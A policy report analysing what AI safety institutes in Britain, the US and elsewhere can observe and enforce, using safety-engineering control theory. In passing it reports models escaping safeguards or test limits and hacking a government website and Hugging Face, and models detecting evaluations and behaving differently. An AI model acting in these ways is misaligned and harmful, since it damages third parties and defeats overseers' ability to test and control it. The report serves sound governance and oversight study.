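# What AI safety institutes can observe and what they can enforce

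## What AI safety institutes are

An AI safety institute is a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. Its staff test what a model can do, such as whether it could help an amateur make a pathogen or break into a company's network, and how easily a user can get around the developer's safeguards. The United Kingdom and the United States founded the first two in November 2023, and other governments have since founded their own. The British and American institutes often examine a model before its public release, but neither can order a company to delay or withdraw one. People disagree about whether institutes without that power make much difference to what companies release. The answer depends partly on who set the institute up, which department it belongs to and how large its budget is.

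The British institute is called UK AISI. The American one has had three names in three years, so this report uses "the US centre" for it throughout.

### From finished training to public launch

The institutes focus mostly on frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The models that qualify change over time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was at the frontier when governments planned the first institutes, but it no longer is. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build most of these models.

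A developer makes a model by training it. Training is an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model does its tasks well, and it can run for months. The developer can use the model as soon as training ends, but customers get it later. Here is how the time between might go, with invented dates.

Training ends on 1 March. On 8 March the company's engineers start using the model to write code and run experiments. This is internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, and it can begin long before launch. Meanwhile the company's safety team runs its own tests. On 29 March the company gives outsiders, including a government institute, access to a nearly finished version. The institute's staff have three weeks for pre-deployment testing, which is evaluation by outsiders before the developer releases a model to customers or the public. They send the company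 their findings, the engineers repair some weak safeguards and adjust the model a little, and the model goes on sale on 5 May.

The "deployment" in "pre-deployment testing" therefore means only public release. In this example, the company's staff had used the model for three weeks before any government tester saw it. The company also picked the date, and the version customers got in May differed slightly from the one the institute had examined.

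This matters because a model can do damage before it has any customers. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report of October 2026, describes an OpenAI model that got past safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. The case came to light in September, and a check just before launch would have come too late to prevent it. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee of the British House of Commons, raised another case in a 2026 letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance*. In July, several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Onwurah asked whether the government still thought developers' voluntary commitments were sufficient.

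### How the two institutes began, and what they became

In April 2023 the British government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce with an initial £100 million. In June Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". On 26 October he announced an institute. It was a research organisation rather than a regulator, and it opened on 2 November, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with the taskforce as its core. Sunak justified it by saying that AI companies could not "mark their own homework".

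The US government announced its own institute in the same week, within days of President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI. It put the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST writes voluntary standards for industry and does not police anyone, so its selection was an early sign that the institute would not be a regulator.

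The British institute changed its name first. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to Onwurah ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* described as a partnership with the Home Office, the interior ministry. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament named the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre as further partners.

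Observers took the new name as a sign that the institute would not work on algorithmic bias or freedom of speech. The AI Security Institute did keep some work outside security in the narrow sense. In mid-2026, it still listed research on whether AI systems behave as their makers intend, how people can oversee systems that do not, and how AI could sway people's views.

The American change came in June 2025 and was more political. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and turned US AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* called its main role "more or less the same", with CAISI continuing to evaluate models, make voluntary agreements with companies and act as industry's contact point in the government.

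That seems right about the tasks but less right about the priorities. In a March 2026 slide deck, NIST (2026) gave CAISI five focus areas: the adoption of AI across the American economy, an international environment that favours American AI, competition with China, the secure deployment of American AI, and its protection from adversaries. The list does not explicitly include danger to the public from American models, although "secure deployment" could cover some of it.

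The third name mostly reflects a change in vocabulary. In late September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* points out that the order for now defines the new term as the same technologies that federal law already counts as AI. CAISI therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in October.

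NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official page, sets out its current mandate. The centre is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with attention to "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also to assess foreign systems, including whether they contain hidden backdoors, and to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". One small office therefore tests American companies' models and also argues their case against foreign regulators, two jobs that can coexist but have conflicting aims.

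Both bodies test models before release, and UK AISI also tests them after launch. In 2026 the US centre, which had renegotiated its earlier agreements, announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), these cover testing both before and after release. NIST's news items include a pre-deployment test that the two institutes ran together under their original names. The US centre's work on Chinese models is different. It published an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after the company released it on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

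### Parent departments, legal basis, money and staff

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up that department. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute's official page now describes it as part of the Cabinet Office, but older descriptions, including some on its own website, still named the former department in mid-2026.

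UK AISI was created without an act of Parliament. A prime minister announced it, a technology secretary renamed it and another prime minister moved it. Ministers have also shown little interest in giving it powers. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to add binding regulatory functions to the institute's advisory role. Answering for the government, Lloyd of Effra (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, announced no such plans and said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Six months later, in the Commons written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) described the institute's job as building an evidence base to inform government decisions.

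The tone had changed by 30 November 2026, when Burnham warned that AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", but the arrangement was still the same. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's independent evaluation, and they remained free to decline.

The US centre has a similar basis. The Commerce Department founded it without an act of Congress, after an executive order that Trump has since repealed, and the centre remained after the repeal. A commerce secretary could presumably redirect it again as easily as Lutnick did, though Congress controls its funding. Its exact place in the department is somewhat unclear. Garance Burke of the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), calls it an independent division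 of the Commerce Department, while NIST refers to it as NIST's own centre. NIST's head is also the centre's acting director, since the centre has had no permanent director for months.

Burke puts the US centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. UK AISI's own figure in mid-2026 was £66 million per financial year, roughly $85 million to $90 million, so the ratio is about right. UK AISI also has priority access to the government's supercomputing programme and lists more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers among its resources.

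The funding gap is likely to widen. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised UK AISI an additional £120 million. The Treasury did not say over how many years, so the annual amount is not yet known. The comparison somewhat overstates the UK's advantage, because the US centre can work with the rest of NIST and with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies, whose spending on AI evaluation is not included in the $10 million.

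UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, strategy and operations staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI. The US centre does not give a headcount on its official page. Burke calls the centre "tiny" and reports that staff have left. As a rough guide, if a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for forty people and leaves nothing for computing.

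### Institutes in other countries

The other institutes are mostly smaller and newer. Japan opened one in February 2024 inside its Information-technology Promotion Agency, with about 23 people. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University in May 2024, with S$10 million a year. South Korea and Canada both founded theirs in November 2024. South Korea's is in a state electronics research institute, with plans for at least 30 staff, and Canada's is under the industry ministry, with CA$50 million over five years. India announced a network of universities and other partners in January 2025 to work on standards and risk identification rather than regulation. Australia followed in November 2025 with A$29.9 million over four years. South Korea's institute has the clearest statutory basis of the six, because the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026,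 allows the science minister to run a safety institute. The other five began as government decisions. None of the six has a public record of testing unreleased frontier models comparable to that of the British or American institute, though some may have had early access in private.

Ten countries and the European Union agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to link their institutes in an international network. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with UK AISI as coordinator.

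The European Commission's AI Office is the EU's member of that network. Unlike the British and American institutes, it enforces a law, the AI Act.

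## What a controller needs, and which parts the institutes lack

The British and American institutes have no law to enforce, but they have some influence because companies sometimes act on their advice. Safety engineering offers a more exact way to describe what the institutes lack. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a problem of control. In her account, accidents happen when nobody keeps a process within safe limits, and they can happen even when every part works as designed.

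Her method for finding such gaps is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain step by step in the *STPA Handbook*. Most of its early uses were in engineering, including spacecraft and missile defence. Leveson also tried it on NASA's management and on drug regulation, but warned that it had been tested less on organisations than on machines. Researchers now use it on AI too. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), for instance, models AI governance as layers of controllers, each acting on the layer below.

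### The four conditions

A controller is a person, organisation or device that uses information about a process to act on it and keep it within limits. Leveson gives four conditions for control, and a thermostat meets all of them.

- The goal condition: the controller has something to hold the process to. For the thermostat, this is a room temperature of, say, 20°C.
- The action condition: the controller can change the state of the process. The thermostat can switch the heating on and off.
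- The observability condition: the controller can find out what state the process is in. The thermostat has a temperature sensor.
- The model condition: the controller has a picture of the process, including its current state and what each action would do to it. The thermostat's picture is tiny: the current temperature, the target, and a rule that heating makes the room warmer.

If someone cuts the wire to the boiler, the thermostat still displays the right temperature, but the room stays cold.

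An air traffic controller needs a much more detailed picture, covering the routes and speeds of many aircraft. The goal is to keep a minimum distance between them, and the information comes from radar and pilots. The controller acts only by giving instructions over the radio, so the action condition doesn't require physical contact with the process.

Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), writing about safety management with nuclear power in mind, name nearly the same four conditions as Leveson: a system model, observability, controllability and a "preference function", which serves as the goal.

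### An institute with an unreleased model

When an institute tests a model a few weeks before launch, for example, the process to control is the release, meaning whether and when the model launches, and with which safeguards.

A controller needs a goal, and the institutes have only part of one. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a stated distance apart, and Leveson and Thomas want every safety constraint to be about that specific. They tell analysts not to use the word "unsafe" when describing hazards, because it doesn't specify which state to avoid. The two institutes' mandates name subjects, such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons, but not a level of capability at which a model should stay unreleased. Some developers set such levels in their own safety policies, so an institute may end up measuring a model against a threshold its developer chose.

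The institutes can observe models only partially. Their staff can run their own tests, but only on the version the developer gives them and only for as long as the developer allows.

The institute also needs a process model, meaning its staff's picture of the release, not the AI model under test. This picture has to cover what the AI can do and what the company is planning, and both parts can be wrong. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that a test can show that an AI has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Some models also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, with detection accuracy of up to 80% in the research Rost cites. A model that fails to complete a dangerous task in a test may therefore still be able to do it.

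*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open the more general question of whether Leveson's approach works for AI models without changes. Engineers usually specify a machine's behaviour step by step, whereas an AI model learns much of its behaviour from examples. I think this is mainly a problem for analysing the inside of a model. Working out who can postpone a launch is much closer to Leveson's NASA study.

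The institutes fall short most clearly on the action condition. They cannot stop a release, compel a company to disclose anything, or make it change a model. Rost grades UK AISI as "failing" on the power to correct AI systems and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can recall medical devices, as "strong". The grades are one analyst's judgement, but the institutes' lack of these powers is documented.

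### Direct and indirect control

An order to delay a launch by two weeks would be a direct control action. Indirect control means changing the release through someone else with the power to act. For example, a finding can lead the developer to postpone, a minister to intervene or a customer to stay away. The handbook's diagrams allow for a controller that cannot act on one process to act on another and observe the effect on the first. An institute can change what a developer knows and then see whether the launch plan changes.

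Whoever acts in the institute's place must also meet the four conditions. The developer has the power to act, but its goals include revenue and beating competitors to market. A minister can call the chief executive or propose a law, but the law would come long after the launch. A customer can refuse to buy, but only if someone tells them about the finding.

Even inside the company, it may be unclear who should receive a warning. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA and two related methods to internal deployment at a generic AI developer, based on published safety policies, laws and other public material. The documents named someone who could expand a model's deployment but no one who could contract it, and they mentioned an authority to pause or restrict without saying who held it. Real companies may well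 have such a person and not disclose the name, but an outsider with an urgent finding would still have to ask who it is.

*Engineering a Safer World* analyses the history of the painkiller Vioxx, in which a single agency, the FDA, used both direct and indirect control. In March 2000 the drug's manufacturer, Merck, announced trial results in which patients on Vioxx had twice the cardiovascular risk of patients on an older drug. The FDA recommended an animal study of the danger in April, but nobody carried it out. Two years later the agency required Merck to mention a possible link to heart attacks and strokes on the label. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, without an order, after another of its own trials had also indicated a higher risk. Information did eventually lead the company to act, but this took four and a half years, and by then Vioxx was bringing in $2.5 billion a year.

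### Twenty-one days of access

Suppose a developer gives an institute 21 days with a new model and plans to launch on day 22. On day 15 the testers find that the model can break into a simulated company network without human help, and that a simple trick defeats the safeguard against this. A proper fix would take twelve days: three for the developer to reproduce the result, five to repair the safeguard and four for the institute to test the repair.

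| Day | State of the release | What the institute can do | Who must act for the launch to move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Access opens | Choose its tests and ask for more time | The developer |
| 15 | Testers make the finding | Send the evidence and recommend a delay | The developer |
| 18 | The developer has reproduced the result | Brief a minister | The developer, perhaps after a minister's call |
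| 21 | Access ends with the repair unfinished | Ask for an extension to test the repair | The developer, which must also agree to the extension |
| 22 | The model launches | Warn public bodies and, if the agreement allows, publish | It is too late to postpone; the developer can restrict or withdraw the model, and customers can wait |

The twelve days end on day 27, so the developer could launch with a tested repair on day 28, six days late. An institute could impose that delay if it had the power to order a hold, but otherwise it would have to persuade the developer to accept it.

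If the testers had found the problem by day 9, there would have been time to repair and retest before the launch without postponing it. The institutes therefore need authority partly because problems are found late, and longer access or faster testing would reduce that need. Neither would help if the developer disagreed about how serious the finding was.

Active safety controls depend on someone or something responding to danger. Leveson points out that detection, measurement, diagnosis and response must all be complete before the loss occurs. In this example, the institute completes the first part in time but has no say over the response.

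The institute may not even learn whether the response worked. Suppose the developer writes on day 23 that the repair is in place. That message shows that engineers changed something, but only a retest can show whether the trick still works. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had a similar problem. An indicator appeared to show that a valve had moved, but it was wired to show only whether the valve had received power.

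### Four ways for advice to fail

STPA analysts examine how each control action could contribute to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas list four ways: the controller doesn't provide the action, provides it when doing so causes harm, provides it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Their running example is an aircraft's automatic brakes, but the four categories also apply fairly well to advice.

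In the simplest case, the institute gives no advice. The testers might hold back an uncertain result until they can confirm it, and the model might launch before they do. Or the developer might never submit the model, which leaves the institute with nothing to report. According to Rost, no British mechanism requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a company declines to give early access.

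An institute's advice can be too lenient or too cautious. Calling a weak safeguard adequate gives the developer a reason to go ahead, while a false alarm may cost the developer a week of sales and make it slower to cooperate next time. Leveson's NASA study counted excessive caution as a risk for much the same reason. Overcautious decisions could have eroded support for the new technical authority that NASA set up after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. A voluntary institute is more exposed to this risk because it depends on the companies' goodwill for access.

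Advice can also be correct but late, like the finding on day 15. The NASA study adds that slow reviews lead engineers to work around the reviewers. A developer could likewise work around the institute by giving it the model only after the launch decision is final.

An institute can stop too soon only when its action is ongoing, so this mistake is possible with a standing warning but not with a single report. Suppose the institute advises public bodies not to connect the new model to their networks, then lifts the warning once the developer has repaired the safeguard, because it assumes that one successful repair has ended the problem. A month later, users find a second way around the safeguard.

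An institute could avoid all four mistakes and still fail to prevent harm. The handbook treats safe instructions that nobody follows as a separate problem, and the NASA study lists good decisions that have too little effect on what engineers build. This is probably the failure to worry about most for a body that can only advise, and better testing alone won't fix it.

### When a test passes for an approval

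Testing without authority can also mislead people. In the example above, the developer could truthfully announce on day 22 that a government institute had tested the model before release. A hospital manager who reads this might conclude that the government had approved the model, when in fact the testers had found a serious weakness and recommended a delay.

Leveson describes the underlying mechanism as a coordination problem in which several parties share responsibility for a check and each assumes another has done it. Her book gives the example of a Titan rocket and the Milstar satellite it carried, both lost because of a typing error in the data loaded into the rocket's software. Each group of developers thought another was testing the software with the actual data, but none was.

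A hospital buying an AI model might skip its own checks because an institute has tested the model, while the institute assumes that the hospital will check whether the model suits medical work. Patients would then be less protected than if the institute had not tested the model at all. An inexpensive survey of purchasing managers could show how often buyers reason this way. An institute can reduce the danger by publishing which version it tested, for which risks, and which findings remained unresolved at launch, but only if its agreement with the developer permits publication.

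### Sensor or controller?

A sceptic could object that the word "controller" overstates the institutes' role. On this view, a body without authority is a sensor that measures the process and reports the reading, while the developer does all the controlling.

Parts of the handbook support the sceptic. Leveson and Thomas say that influencing another component, or triggering a response from it, is not enough for control. A high temperature reading may cause a controller to turn on a fan, but the reading is still feedback. A pilot who declares an emergency obliges air traffic control to respond but doesn't control it. Leveson and Thomas tie control to authority, and an institute has no authority over a developer. They also say a diagram can expose flaws such as feedback that goes to someone who can't act on it.

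Other passages in the same book support the case for indirect control. Control doesn't imply obedience, since pilots may disregard an instruction when safety requires it. Control also involves pursuing a goal and supervising others, and an institute does some of both when it chooses what to test, recommends a repair and checks the result. The handbook counts culture, insurance and self-interest among the social means of controlling safety. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) goes further and classes requests from external scrutineers as control actions on a developer. *Engineering a Safer World* also says that safety doesn't always require government regulation. Leveson prefers company management to take responsibility, with government stepping in where companies are unwilling or unable to.

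The sceptic seems to be right about the release date. Air traffic controllers have legal authority behind their instructions, and an insurer can raise its price or refuse cover. If a developer ignores an institute's recommendation, the institute can do nothing comparable, except publicise the matter where its agreement allows. The case for calling the institute a controller is stronger for smaller matters, such as repairing a particular safeguard, where the developer often has its own reasons to cooperate.

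Leveson and Thomas think that mislabelling a control action as feedback rarely changes the results of an analysis, because a missing or late message shows up as a problem under either label. The label matters more for policy. If the institutes are sensors, funding better tests will achieve little unless someone with power pays attention to the results. If they exercise indirect control, better tests and closer relations with developers might be enough.

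Evidence to decide between the two views could come from cases in which the institute wanted something disruptive, such as a delay, and the developer's own staff had been ready to launch. Counting the changes that developers made after testing would not be enough, because a company may fix an easy problem for its own reasons or may already have found it. If the sensor view is right, developers will accept easy repairs and refuse delays, and a finding alone will achieve as much as a finding with a recommendation. If institutes have indirect control, recommendations and follow-up will have an effect beyond that of the finding, and some launches will be postponed. Testing this would take a dated record of what the institute found, what it asked for, what the developer already knew and what the developer then did.

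## What developers agree to when they give governments early access

How hard an institute can press a developer depends first on what the two have agreed. In the 21-day example, the institute needed the developer to give it more time with the model, delay the launch, fix the problem, report whether the fix worked, and let it publish. A contract or a law could guarantee each of these, but as far as outsiders can tell, the existing agreements guarantee almost none of them.

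A voluntary access agreement lets an institute test a developer's models even though no law requires the developer to allow it. The agreement can still impose obligations, including on the government, which has to protect the developer's secrets. It also lets the institute do things it otherwise could not, such as test a model with its safeguards switched off. The developer decides anything the agreement leaves open, because it holds the model and sets the launch date.

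### The American memoranda of 2024

On 29 August 2024 the US centre, then called US AISI, announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each "establishes the framework" for the institute to receive access to "major new models" before and after their public release.

This commitment is loose. The announcement doesn't define what counts as a major new model, so a company could retrain an existing model for six weeks, make it twice as good at finding flaws in software, call the result an update, and show it to nobody until launch. NIST also gave no minimum number of days for testing and no rule about how finished the version must be. The memoranda may settle some of this, but NIST does not appear to have published them.

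US AISI planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST did not mention any duty to adopt the suggestions or explain a refusal. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding, so the institute presumably could not have sued a company for access to a model it withheld.

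At that time, developers also had to share safety test results with the government, a requirement that the Trump administration later cancelled, according to AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. Since then, federal testers have depended more on what companies choose to share.

### The American agreements of 2026

By May 2026 the US centre, by then called CAISI, had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies these as the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. On 5 May CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Outsiders know all five mainly from press releases, so it is unclear what the renegotiation changed for OpenAI and Anthropic.

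The fullest official account is NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. When it was published, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. The agreements also provide for assessments after release, so the total probably includes some of those. NIST did not report how many of the evaluations led a developer to change anything.

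Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. An ordinary commercial model may refuse to plan a cyber-attack even if it is able to, and testers learn little about its abilities from refusals alone. The word "frequently" suggests that this is common practice but not a guaranteed right, so a company could presumably supply only the version with safeguards and still comply with its agreement.

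The agreements support testing in classified environments, where staff can use secret information, such as information about weapons. Evaluators from other agencies may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. Secret information can make a test more realistic but also make its results harder to publish, so the company might receive a warning that its customers are not allowed to read.

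NIST expects the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so the company decides whether to fix any problems. NIST also says the agreements leave room to respond quickly to advances in AI. This flexibility helps testers who discover a new kind of risk partway through, because a fixed list of permitted tests would hinder them, but it is less helpful when they want to hold a company to a promise.

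### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that extended early access well beyond the Commerce Department. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

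The benchmark measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and the agencies use it to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, determines in consultation with other officials which models reach the threshold and are therefore "covered frontier models". Because the threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would presumably stay below it.

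The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. One aim is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. An electricity company, for instance, might use an early copy to find weaknesses in its own network before criminals get the same tool. The government's access comes with conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.

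Suppose a company plans to give a covered model to trusted partners on 1 June and to the public on 1 July. Government access would begin on 2 May at the earliest. Thirty days is a maximum, so the company would also comply with the order if it handed the model over on 29 May. If the testers found a serious problem on 31 May, the company could still give the model to its partners on 1 June.

The government also has to examine a model to determine whether it is covered, but a developer that never asks for that determination does not have to submit the model. In that case, the NSA could probably assess it only after its release. Because the benchmarking process is classified, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has withheld a covered model from the government.

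Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Preclearance means a company needs the government's approval before it can launch. The clause cannot prevent Congress from passing a licensing law, however, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The government has also used stronger means outside the voluntary scheme. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

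According to the same briefing, a voluntary review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria for covered models were too narrow, or the review was too short. The briefing adds that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their 1 August deadline, and an official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day the White House briefed leading AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor expected the framework to mirror existing evaluations, in which case it may have changed little.

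In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) pieced together some of the framework's contents from unnamed sources and press reports. The companies at the briefing agreed to the arrangement. It seems to cover closed models (those not released for download) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. Her source said neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined. Open-weight models appear to be excluded, and companies that make them were unsure whether they could submit one. Officials from several parts of the administration, rather than a single agency, would carry out the reviews.

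Officials reportedly told companies to submit versions as close to launch-ready as possible. Testers then examine nearly the same model that customers will get, but they find problems late, as in the 21-day example. Testing an early version as well would give the developer more warning, although the model might change considerably before launch.

One reported term could matter more than the others because it might restrict internal deployment, which none of the announced testing agreements is known to do. During the review, the submitted model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan, who takes this phrase from the news site Axios, reads it to mean that a company's staff could make only limited use of the model while the government examined it. But the phrase could also refer only to the copy in the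 secure environment, leaving staff free to use another copy elsewhere. Only the text of the framework could settle which reading is correct.

The White House had still not published that text on 10 September, when CBS News reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or even disclose that one had taken place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention it a week earlier, when he called the process "productive". Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework made public. As of early December 2026, the White House does not appear to have released it.

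The secrecy makes it harder to judge how voluntary the framework is. A company that was not at the briefing may have to decide whether to join without having read the terms. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who calls the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He has a point, since customers may come to prefer models that the government has reviewed, and a company that sells to federal agencies may not want to offend them. But no known term of the framework bars a company from selling an unreviewed model, as a licensing requirement would. Thierer's case would be much stronger if a company had lost government contracts or faced an investigation for declining a review.

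### The British memoranda

The British government has been more open about its agreements. It published a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025 and one with OpenAI in July 2025. Both are general statements of cooperation and are not legally binding. They deal largely with the use of AI in public services and the economy, and work with UK AISI is only one part of them. Google DeepMind's memorandum with UK AISI, announced in December 2025, is more technical and concerns joint safety research, including shared access to models and data. Microsoft made an agreement with UK AISI in 2026.

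A British reader can check some of what the companies have promised in general terms, but the memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI do not specify practical details such as how many days of testing the institute gets before a launch or how soon a developer must reply to a finding.

### The White House Accord

The American government's next step brought in auditors from outside the government. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI. It is 308 words long, according to AP, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces much of it.

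The Accord is not an access agreement, since it gives government testers no right to see a model. Each company instead commits itself to four "layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment for risks such as cyber-attacks and chemical weapons, and that keep the models from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that any problems are fixed;
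- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from these teams and auditors and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The Accord goes further than pre-deployment testing in one respect, because its controls begin during training. They could catch an incident like the Hugging Face hack, which happened long before any launch check would have taken place.

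However, each company chooses and pays its own external auditor. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Large companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, but in the US those firms apply standards that their clients did not write, and a separate regulator inspects their work. The Accord's signatories meet regularly to set their own standards.

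The auditor's task is also narrower than an institute's. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls work as intended, but a control can work as intended and still miss a danger its designers never considered. For example, an alarm may detect every attempt to enter a company's payroll system while a model copies files from somewhere else. A good auditor would probably point this out, but the wording does not require an independent test of everything the model can do.

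No signatory promised to postpone a release. A joint promise to do so might also create legal problems. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that even the regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, finds no formal enforcement mechanism. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports no new regulatory requirements. The signatories said it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told AP that the Accord was "no substitute for hard law" and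 pointed out that model generations are now only weeks apart.

In October the NSA, NIST and the federal cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent breaks through its controls without being told to. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they include using independent external auditors and assessing risk before each training run or evaluation. Under these practices, a company should start or resume such work only when its leadership is satisfied with the result of the assessment. The practices give companies more practical detail than the Accord, but each company's own leaders still decide when it is safe to continue.

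The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when officials met the signatories. SpaceX attended that meeting, although xAI had signed the Accord. According to the White House's statement, reported by CNA (2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing its internal controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

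The auditor can therefore arrive a month before the standards do. That could be useful if the company lets the auditor criticise a draft, but an auditor who starts in early January may have little to measure the controls against. Because the promises have dates, anyone will be able to check on 1 January whether a company has announced its process. It will be harder to find out whether the controls work, because the published terms do not require a company to release its auditor's report.

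### What each instrument requires

The table compares the American and British instruments on five things an institute might need from a developer. "None known" means that the text is unpublished and the official statements and press reports mention no such duty.

| Instrument | Must the developer give access? | Must it wait? | Must it fix problems? | Must it answer findings? | Must it allow publication? |
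| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024, since renegotiated (texts unpublished) | Agreed in outline, but not legally binding | None known | None known; testers offer suggestions | None known | None known |
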